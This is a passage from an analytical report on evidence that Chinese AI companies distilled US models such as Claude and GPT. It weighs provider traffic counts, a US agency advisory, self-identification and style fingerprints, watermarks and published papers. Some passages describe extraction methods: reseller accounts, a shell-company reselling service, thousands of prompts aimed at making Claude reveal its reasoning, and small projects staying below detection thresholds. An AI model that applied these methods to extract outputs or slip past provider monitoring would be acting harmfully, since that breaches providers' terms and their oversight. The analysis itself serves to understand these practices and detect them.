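This is good evidence that people at these companies used Claude heavily. Estimating a total is harder because resellers serve many customers through the same accounts. One network Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but it hasn't explained how it divided shared traffic or how large the error might be.

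The counts also miss text that a developer gets from someone else. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic infers that the aim was to collect customers' exchanges. The September report gives no count for either company.

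### What the requests were for

Anthropic describes all the September figures as the scale of distillation attacks, but its own account shows that the exchanges served several purposes.

Some of these exchanges served the companies' own customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and showed them the replies as Kimi's. That is about 30,000 a day, or an eighth of Moonshot's average daily traffic from May to July. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools. Anyone who tested these models through the companies' own services could have been unknowingly scoring Claude. Anthropic doesn't say that this affected any benchmark, and evaluators who run the downloaded weights themselves avoid the problem.

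In other exchanges, Claude processed text that a developer already had. Z.ai used most of its 3 million exchanges in June to clean up reasoning traces it had taken from Claude earlier. It also had Claude judge its models' answers, filter training data and write tasks with tests. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training examples. One finished example may take several exchanges, so there are probably far fewer examples than exchanges.

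The totals may also include failed attempts. One developer sent over 12,000 requests to find out which would get Claude to reveal its reasoning, and Anthropic says the vast majority failed.

Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments and to study model design. Using code that a model wrote to run a training system isn't distillation, because no student model is trained to reproduce that code. This help could still speed up Alibaba's work, and Alibaba would lose it, along with new training data from Claude, if it lost access.

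### From a count to a benefit

As with OpenAI's logs, the requests alone don't show that a developer trained on the replies. But Anthropic may have other evidence. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Claude would have handled the code that turned collected text into training data. If Anthropic has similar records for Alibaba, they would explain how it can say that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it hasn't published any. Its claim about training is still more specific than anything OpenAI has said publicly about R1.

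Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these developers collected. This makes some benefit from the training likely, but the September report does not give the size of the gains or compare them with what the developers could have done without Claude.

The money involved is also some evidence. At OpenAI's price for Sol, $30 per million output tokens, the 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens in the higher estimate for Alibaba would cost $45 million to $113 million. A company would be unlikely to spend that much to save a few days. But resellers charge much less than the official price, and if each exchange produced 1,000 new tokens, the output would cost under $5 million even at full price. Alibaba's traffic therefore suggests that its engineers found Claude useful but doesn't show that they found it indispensable.

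Lambert judged in February that 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek V4, which came out in April. The 12.1 million exchanges date from July, too late to have contributed to V4. Unless Anthropic missed a lot of earlier traffic, V4 came within a few months of the frontier with little direct help from Claude, though DeepSeek could have used other American models. Lambert's judgement shouldn't be applied to DeepSeek's later models, because the July count is 80 times the one he assessed.

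The counts are evidence that stronger Chinese companies distil too, not only weaker ones. Alibaba and Moonshot, which have the two largest totals in the September report, have both held the top Chinese score on the ECI. Leading developers evidently think outputs from American models are worth having, even if they gain less from each one than a company further behind.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies, too, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

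The agencies said the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state did so.

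The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the activity, but neither shows how much a model's ability depends on distillation. A developer can send millions of requests to clean its data and still get most of its model's ability from its own pretraining and reinforcement learning. The agencies also say that distillation makes development timelines "significantly shorter". This claim bears most directly on China's lag, but they don't say how many months distillation saves.

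The agencies give the most detail on DeepSeek and Moonshot, listing the American models and the skills involved. They don't publish request logs or account numbers, or explain how they know this. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, complain that the advisory "provided no evidence". This is roughly true of what the agencies published, though intelligence agencies often keep evidence secret to protect its source.

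The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic. SecureWorld's summary of it includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic had described both in February, so the advisory doesn't confirm them by repeating them. But it also names StepFun, which Anthropic hadn't accused, and covers American companies whose traffic Anthropic can't see.

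The agencies date Alibaba's distillation of Claude to late 2025 as well. Anthropic's February post doesn't mention Alibaba, so if the agencies are right, Anthropic either hadn't detected that traffic or hadn't yet traced it to Alibaba. Some of the large rise between its February and September figures would then come from better detection rather than more distillation.

### American models that came out after V3 and R1

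The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. Most of them didn't exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, in December 2024 and January 2025.

| First available | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 |
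| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |

OpenAI never released models under the last two names. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both released in April 2025, though the first could instead be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024. If either reading is right, nine or ten of the 12 models came out after both Chinese models.

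Later versions could explain some of this, because DeepSeek kept the names and updated the models. It released a new version of R1 in May 2025 (TheZvi, *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*). V3.1 followed in August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 (Goldman, 2025, *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*), and V3.2 came out that December. If "V3" means every version up to V3.2, DeepSeek had time to train on all 12 models.

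The claim about R1 is harder to defend. The May version came out only six days after Claude Sonnet 4 and before any of the four models released from July to September. It could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, but not from GPT-5.

Whichever versions the agencies mean, either their list or the period they give is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so nobody outside Anthropic could have distilled it by mid-2025. The agencies describe R1 as a model "released in early 2025", and in the same passage they dispute the training cost that DeepSeek published with the original V3, so a reader would naturally take the list to be about the original models too.

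The list also leaves out o1, the most likely source of the reasoning that OpenAI says DeepSeek employees extracted. The only models on the list that clearly predate R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which aren't reasoning models. The agencies say DeepSeek took skills including legal work, creative writing, answering questions and acting as an assistant, but they don't list mathematics.

The list for Moonshot has smaller oddities. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits this kind of use, and it lists both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same Google model. The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for that. Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, in which Z.ai tried to distill Fable.

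The agencies could be right that DeepSeek distilled American models throughout 2025, and have only got the names and dates wrong. But these errors make the advisory weak evidence about why R1 followed o1 so quickly. They are also a reason to be cautious about the advisory's more sweeping claims, which are harder to check than a release date.

### Replies from China

China's Ministry of Commerce had already answered similar accusations in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation with comments by the Georgetown research centre CSET, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that companies in both countries commonly distil.

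The ministry took a similar position the day after the advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese AI companies. The ministry also objected to American threats over "Chinese companies' distillation practices". That phrase implies that Chinese companies do distil models, but not necessarily Claude or GPT, since developers also distil their own models and open ones.

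The ministry accused the US of double standards, saying that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. Nvidia and Thinking Machines have indeed disclosed this, but DeepSeek permits distillation of R1, whereas Anthropic forbids Chinese companies even to use Claude.

According to a longer Chinese account, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the ministry responded that some American AI companies were abusing their market position by putting broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. It also suspected the US government of using its authority to support those terms. On this view, the distillation is unauthorised partly because the terms are too restrictive. This is an argument about what American companies should allow, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's counts. The ministry offered no other explanation for the traffic.

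Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied differently, attributing China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

The companies have said very little. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, and none of the six companies in the advisory responded to The Next Web. A company facing possible sanctions has reasons to keep quiet whether or not the accusation is true, so their silence isn't much evidence. They could settle part of the dispute by publishing where their fine-tuning data came from.

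## Self-identification and writing style as evidence of training on US outputs

Chinese developers haven't published where their fine-tuning data came from, but anyone can question their models and look for signs of training on a US model's outputs. Two possible signs are that a model identifies itself as another company's model or that its writing resembles that model's.

### Models that give the wrong name

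DeepSeek-V3 became the best-known case within days of its release in December 2024. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* reported that the AI researcher Lucas Beyer sampled eight of the model's answers about its identity, and that five named ChatGPT and three named DeepSeek-V3. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* found in tests that the model also answered questions about DeepSeek's API with instructions for OpenAI's.

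When asked its name, a language model gives the answer its training made most likely, unless its developer has put the name in hidden instructions at the start of the conversation. A model that was neither trained on its name nor given it in instructions can learn the wrong one from ChatGPT's answers on the web, even if its developer bought nothing from OpenAI.

Distillation is a poor explanation for some of the early cases. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) report in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that Google's Gemini-Pro, when questioned in Chinese, answered that it was Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They put 77 questions to 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. They attributed this to hallucination rather than copying, because those seven models' outputs differed substantially from those of other models. That difference makes it unlikely that any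 of the seven was simply ChatGPT under another name. But it doesn't rule out distillation, because a model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers would also write differently from ChatGPT.

Western models also misidentify their developers. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. A model from the French company Mistral named Anthropic, and models from two American companies, Arcee and Prime Intellect, named DeepSeek. Models from the largest American developers make this mistake less often. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials. In one of the other six, OpenAI's o4-mini answered that it was Claude Instant.

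Rates are much higher when researchers ask indirectly. For *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) wrote 12 prompts that hide the question in a story or a picture. One asks the model to complete a sign in a future museum exhibit about itself, beginning "This creation was developed by". They held ten conversations per prompt with each of 16 models, leaving out the pictures for models that only read text. Another model judged the answers. The table gives the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity.

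| Model | Developer | Direct false claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Alibaba | 74% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | 14% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 11% |

Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rates of false claims for GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 were close to zero. Krishna and Jain call their results correlational and found that the judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones.

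Alibaba's rate fell by 60 points between Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, although Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train both. If so, the distillation continued, and the rate probably fell because Alibaba had trained the newer model more carefully to give its own name.

DeepSeek apparently hasn't made the same effort. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. This adds little support to the October report that a version of this model had benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra, because Beyer got almost the same rate from V3 two years earlier, long before GPT-6 Astra existed. Tian considers such answers useless for identifying a model, partly because a system prompt could make every substitute model in the experiment claim to be the model it had replaced.

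The model's answer may also be correct. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some of its users' requests to Claude, so a researcher who gets the answer "Claude" from Kimi on Moonshot's own service may be talking to Claude.

### The same models before and after fine-tuning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried harder to elicit wrong answers. Their software started with 50 prompts designed to get around a model's training, kept the ones that worked and rewrote them to find better ones. DeepSeek-V3 falsely named another known model in 25% of attempts and R1 in 29%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. Some prompts may have suggested the answer, however. When the team counted only answers containing an identity-related keyword that was not in the prompt, V3's rate fell to 7% and R1's to 5%.

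The team also compared base models, fresh from pretraining, with the fine-tuned versions that people normally use.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the higher rates to a higher degree of distillation in the base models. A simpler explanation is that base models were trained on a lot of web text about ChatGPT, and developers haven't yet trained them to give their own names. A model from Meta, an American company, has the highest rate. Fine-tuning almost eliminated Qwen's wrong answers, although it can't have removed whatever the model had learned from other models' text.

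Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed to learn from GPT's outputs, yet it mostly answered that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI. They infer that Microsoft deliberately prepared the training data on the model's identity.

A model's false claim to be another model is more informative when the name it gives is an unusual one. Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919, from September 2024, named Claude in 32% of its false claims about its identity, while the open Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT. It also refused requests as Claude does, first declining to play a role and then introducing itself as Claude. Claude's answers were probably much rarer on the web than ChatGPT's at the time, so accidental training on them is a weaker explanation. The US agencies' advisory dates Alibaba's distillation of Claude only to late 2025. Alibaba may have started more than a year earlier,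 or may have used a dataset that someone else had collected from Claude.

### How a classifier recognises a model's writing

Style is harder for a developer to remove than a name, because it runs through every answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how distinctive it is. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each. They then used 10,000 answers per model to train a classifier to predict which of the five models wrote an answer. On answers it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

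To find out what the classifier was using, the team altered the answers and trained it again.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Words in random order, without formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

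Most of the signal that identifies a model is in its choice of words. GPT-4o tended to write "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". Headings, bold text and lists also helped a lot in telling models apart. The content differs between models too, since having another model translate the text into Chinese removed the original wording but barely reduced identification accuracy.

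Sun and colleagues then tested whether a student model inherits its teacher's style. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on UltraChat, a public dataset of conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before this fine-tuning and 59.8% of the time afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. Training on a teacher's text therefore leaves a recognisable style, which can identify the teacher under controlled conditions.

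When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over a conversation that Claude Sonnet had begun, it wrote more like Claude, and the share of its replies that Tian's classifier correctly labelled as not Claude's fell from 97% to 72%. This change came from imitating a few turns of Claude's writing, not from training, so a test for distillation should start with an empty conversation.

### When the true author isn't an option

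Sun and colleagues also tested classifiers on text from a model they had never seen, by adding Phi-4 to the original five models, leaving out one at a time and checking which of the others its answers most resembled. The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. That fits Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, but most of Claude's and Gemini's answers were also attributed to ChatGPT. For DeepSeek-V3, 76% of answers were attributed to Phi-4. The two models came out in the same month, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained V3 on Phi-4's outputs. Both were probably trained on text from OpenAI's models, whether bought or found on the web.

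This kind of test always returns a match, even when the true source is not among the candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some methods for tracing a model's origins just choose the most similar candidate.

The best-known result about R1's style comes from Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting plagiarism and AI-written text. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three classifiers on text from OpenAI, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, and accepted a classification only when all three agreed. They then used 13,000 prompts to test four models whose text was not in the training data.

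| Model | Attributed to OpenAI | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | 25.7% |
| Mixtral | 26% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | under 1% | 99.3% |
| Grok-1 | 0% | 100% |

This test is better than a forced choice because it allows the classifiers to disagree, and R1 clearly stands out. Copyleaks has a commercial interest in a striking result and advertises this one on its home page, *Empowering Originality*. A more serious problem is that the classifiers almost never matched Phi-4 to OpenAI, even though Phi-4 learned heavily from GPT's outputs and is the only model in the table whose training on such outputs is undisputed.

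The prompts may also have contributed to the match. Some came from alpaca-gpt4, a public dataset that pairs each prompt with an answer from GPT-4. If DeepSeek's training data included that dataset, R1 was trained on GPT-4's answers to some of the same prompts.

Lee and colleagues used a judge model to rate how similar two models' answers are on a scale from 1 to 5. On maths problems, R1's answers scored 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview's, slightly above the 4.50 for a later version of o1. But the measure probably reflects something other than training on another model's outputs, such as a common way of setting out a correct solution. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, scored only 3.77 for similarity to R1.

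### How much a match should change the odds

Copyleaks reports a false-positive rate of 0.04%, which measures how often its classifiers confuse the four model families they were trained on. It doesn't measure how often they would match an unfamiliar model to OpenAI when its developer had never deliberately distilled an OpenAI model, so a match isn't near-certain proof of deliberate distillation. Training on ordinary web text can also cause a match, as can training on a public dataset like UltraChat, which a developer can download without sending OpenAI any requests.

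Suppose an analyst initially sees a 50% chance that a developer deliberately distilled OpenAI's models. Suppose also that 80% of developers who did so would show a strong style match, as would 40% of those who didn't. Among 100 such developers, 40 of the 50 who distilled would match, as would 20 of the 50 who didn't. Of the 60 who match, 40 distilled, so a match should raise the analyst's estimate from 50% to 67%.

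More generally, if p is the starting probability, a is the match rate with deliberate distillation and b is the rate without it, the new probability is

a·p / (a·p + b·(1 − p)).

The table keeps a at 80% and varies the other two. Apart from Copyleaks' 0.04%, the numbers are invented.

| Match rate without deliberate distillation | New probability, starting from 50% | New probability, starting from 20% |
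|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 99.95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 89% | 67% |
| 40% | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |

Nobody has measured the right rate for the first column. Doing so would require a large group of models with fully known training histories, including some whose developers avoided OpenAI's text except for what was on the web. Three comparison models are not enough. Given how often unfamiliar models resemble ChatGPT in Sun's test, a rate between 10% and 40% seems more reasonable than 0.04%. The 80% may be too high, considering Phi-4.

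R1's style is therefore modest evidence of deliberate distillation. Some distillation was already likely given OpenAI's account of what DeepSeek employees did on its service, and the Copyleaks result makes it slightly more likely.

### Changes between versions and planted marks

A change in a model's style can be more informative than its resemblance to another model. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the Australian developer Sam Paech found that its preferred words and expressions had moved from OpenAI's towards those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Researchers suspect DeepSeek cloned Gemini data* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Paech took this as evidence that DeepSeek had trained the new version on Gemini's outputs. *DeepSeek may have used Google’s Gemini to train its latest model* reported that another developer thought the model's reasoning traces read like Gemini's, but cautioned that Paech's finding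 was no "smoking gun".

Accidental training on AI outputs from the web explains this change in wording less well than it explains V3's self-identification as ChatGPT, because the web can't have changed much in the four months between the two versions. DeepSeek must have changed something in its training. It may plausibly have switched to distilling a different model, and US agencies list Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models it distilled. But new reinforcement learning or a different set of human-written examples could also have changed the wording.

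*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) turns this idea into a formal test. It compares a suspect model with an earlier model from the same family and checks which teacher the suspect has become more similar to. The test requires the same answer from two separate sets of prompts. In experiments, it identified the true teacher almost every time. Subtracting the earlier model removes much of the resemblance that both versions got from the web. It also removes any influence from a teacher that the developer was already using.

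Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, build the comparison models themselves. They train some on a teacher's reasoning traces and others only on reference answers, then measure how well each predicts the teacher's reasoning. This gives the scores to expect with and without distillation, so they can convert a suspect model's score into a p-value, the probability of a score at least that extreme if the suspect had trained independently. With a 3-billion-parameter suspect, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%. Doing this for a trillion-parameter model would be extremely expensive. The independent models would also need to have trained on the same web text as the suspect, or the test could misclassify accidental exposure as distillation.

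A company can also watermark its model's text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark that makes a model slightly favour certain tokens in certain contexts. After the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 40,000 watermarked texts, their detector flagged 79% to 81% of that model's own writing, depending on which teacher model had produced the texts. It flagged only about 1% of the writing of models trained on text without the watermark. The watermark can't appear by coincidence, but it could enter another developer's training data through watermarked answers that users post online. The company has to add it before anyone collects the text, so it can't help with R1 unless OpenAI was already watermarking its outputs in 2024.

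### Resemblance and ability

A strong fingerprint can show that a model's training data included another model's text, directly or through an intermediary, and sometimes which model wrote it. It doesn't show whether the developer meant to include that text, and it is little help in estimating how much was included. The 40,000 marked texts came to about 20 million tokens, a twentieth of the lowest estimate for Xiaomi, the smallest user in Anthropic's September counts.

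The link between style and ability matters most for the lag, and it is even weaker. In the Berkeley imitation study, student models trained on general conversations learned to write like ChatGPT without improving on standard benchmarks. R1 could likewise have learned to sound like an OpenAI model without gaining any of its mathematical ability from one.

A student model can also gain ability from a teacher without its outputs revealing the teacher. A developer can delete every answer that mentions Claude or ChatGPT, have its own model rewrite the rest, and finish with examples that teach the student its own name and a set writing style. If the developer uses Claude only to write tasks and grade attempts, the student never trains on Claude's answers, and Claude could save the developer months of work without leaving any trace in the student's writing.

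## What Chinese papers, patents and company documents disclose

Some Chinese researchers have published how they used American models, so readers don't have to infer it from the text their models produce. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job adverts and government documents, and concluded that distillation had moved beyond academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

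According to an account published by AsiaOne, researchers get US models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies have built software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the material for training smaller Chinese models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can pay once for an expensive answer to a hard problem and use it to train several models.

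The Reuters review doesn't show how many Chinese companies do this. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) points out that it wasn't a survey, and Reuters presumably looked for documents that mentioned the practice. Some of the documents are also weak evidence. A patent describes a method that its owner wants to protect but may not use, and a job advert shows only that a company wanted to hire someone. Papers are better evidence because they often name the teacher and student models and give the number of examples.

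### What Beijing encourages

Chinese government policies encourage distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy in manufacturing, but they don't direct companies to distil American models. A factory could follow these policies by distilling a Chinese model with downloadable weights, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, into a small model that sorts inspection reports.

The Ministry of Commerce has defended distillation in similarly general terms. In its September reply to the US agencies, it said the technique makes models learn more efficiently and matters for the AI industry in many countries, according to Xinhua.

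US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that collecting American models' output could in some cases be intellectual-property theft. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

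All this suggests that the Chinese government knows about the copying, but not that it directs the copying. A company under pressure to distil will still want the best teacher model available, which has often been American, and the government hasn't promised to discourage companies from using American models this way.

### GPT-4 as a teacher for small Qwen models

The clearest example from a large company is *DistilQwen2.5* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, April 2025), a paper by four researchers at Alibaba Cloud. It describes improving the public Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers started with public and in-house collections of instructions and answers, then used stronger models to expand and clean them. Those models wrote and answered new instructions, reworded existing ones, selected the most useful pairs and checked the facts. Alibaba's own Qwen-max processed the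 Chinese text, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o processed the other languages.

After fine-tuning the students on this material, the team trained them further on the token probabilities of larger Qwen2.5 models. To save storage, it kept only the ten most likely tokens at each position, whose probabilities added up to almost 1. The table gives the students' AlpacaEval 2.0 scores in percent, adjusted for the length of their answers.

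| Student | Original | After training on teachers' text | After larger Qwen models' probabilities as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 1.5B | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| 3B | 18.0 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| 7B | 31.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the text. AlpacaEval's prompts are in English, so GPT-4 and GPT-4o were probably responsible for most of it. The Alibaba team says smaller students improved more, which is true in relative terms. The smallest student's score almost doubled while the largest's rose by about a tenth, but the largest gained more points.

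It's less clear that the students became more able. The usual judge for AlpacaEval is a version of GPT-4, and a student trained on GPT-4's writing may have learned a style that the judge scores highly, much as the Berkeley team's students earned high ratings from people by sounding like ChatGPT. The paper's results by subject partly support this explanation. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten, the smallest student's writing improved from 6.08 to 6.68, while its mathematics stayed at 4.65 and its coding went from 4.00 to 4.08. The 1.5-billion-parameter student did improve at reasoning, from 3.9 to 4.8, but each subject has only a handful of questions.

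The project was small, and the team trained every student on one server with eight Nvidia A800 chips. The paper is good evidence that people at Alibaba used GPT-4 to train Qwen models, which may well have been unauthorised under OpenAI's terms. Because the team started from finished Qwen2.5 models that anyone could download, the paper is only weak evidence about how Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 itself.

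The paper also describes a 3-billion-parameter model that Alibaba distilled to complete database queries for customers of its data platform. It did almost as well as the 7-billion-parameter model Alibaba had been using and ran 1.4 times as fast. Alibaba trained it on its own collection of queries, and News Made Clear notes that the paper doesn't establish that American output went into each application. Distillation can be in mainstream industrial use in China even if most of the teacher models aren't American.

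### GPT-4o's plans for a team of agents

In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan published *AgentConductor* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a more specialised use. In this system, several AI agents work together on competitive programming problems. A small model called the orchestrator estimates how hard a problem is, selects the agents to work on it and writes a plan that sets which agents act at each step and which outputs they read. If the resulting code fails its tests, the orchestrator writes a new plan.

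The orchestrator was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and its first training examples came from GPT-4o. The team took 450 contest problems from three sets, spread evenly over three levels of difficulty, and asked GPT-4o for one plan each. Software checked that the plans had the right format, weren't duplicates and weren't too complicated for the problem. The team then produced revised plans for different kinds of failure, which brought the total to 2,700. Another 300 starting examples from two easier sets brought it to 4,500. Both totals equal six plans per problem, probably one original and a revision for each of the five ways code can fail in the paper's scoring scheme.

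After fine-tuning on these plans, the orchestrator was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded code that passed its tests and penalized invalid or overcomplicated plans. The full system was up to 14.6% more accurate than the best competing one. That gain comes from the design and the reinforcement learning as well as GPT-4o's plans, so it doesn't show how much the plans alone contributed.

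This is a cheap way to start reinforcement learning with a teacher model. If each plan took 1,000 output tokens, 4,500 plans would cost about $135 at OpenAI's current price for Sol. They would equal about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi, the smallest user in its September counts. A provider looking for unusually heavy traffic would probably not notice a project this small.

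It probably didn't depend on an American model either. By the time the paper came out, GPT-4o was 21 months old, and anyone could download DeepSeek-V3.2, which was much stronger on most tests. The researchers may have started before V3.2 existed, or used GPT-4o out of habit. Either way, losing access to GPT-4o by 2026 would have made little difference to their work.

Chinese models also became good enough to replace GPT-4 in Alibaba's work on other languages. Wang, Yan and colleagues remark in a caption that any sufficiently capable model could replace the teacher models. A year later, *Marco-MoE* (2026), a paper on a family of open multilingual models, reported using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to translate English questions and answers into other languages. In a trial, the team trained a small Qwen3 base model on a further 100 billion tokens, half translated material and half ordinary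 web text, and its scores improved by an average of 1.4% across 29 languages.

### DeepSeek-V4 and its own specialists

None of these student models comes near the top Chinese score. DeepSeek-V4 was close to it when it came out in April 2026, and its technical report describes distillation as a main stage of its training. The teachers were DeepSeek's own models, so this description is not an admission of the "distillation attacks" on US models discussed in Council on Foreign Relations commentary on V4.

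DeepSeek's V4 report describes how the company trained separate copies of its base model for different domains, including mathematics, coding, agentic work and following instructions. Each copy went through supervised fine-tuning on examples from its domain and then reinforcement learning. This produced more than ten specialist models, which DeepSeek then had to combine into one general-purpose model.

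It did this by on-policy distillation, the kind of teacher feedback on a student's own attempts that Alibaba used for its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. Training minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · Σ q(v) · log( q(v) / pᵢ(v) ),

where q is the student's probability for token v, pᵢ is that of specialist i and wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives the specialist. The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, with the student and the teacher swapped, so each token counts in proportion to how likely the student is to write it. If a student gives Sydney 35% as the capital of Australia and the specialist gives it 7%, Sydney adds 0.35 · log(0.35/0.07), or about 0.56, to the total. Training pushes the 35% down.

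A version that takes less compute scores only the token the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this made training noisy and often unstable, so the company used the specialists' probabilities for all the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. An outsider can't do this through Claude's API, and Claude also divides text into different tokens than DeepSeek's models do.

On-policy distillation replaced a stage of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for V3.2. DeepSeek says its software for working with so many teacher models lets it develop new releases substantially faster. But it would save any such time even without access to American models' outputs, so the saving doesn't contribute to the difference between the measured and the counterfactual lag.

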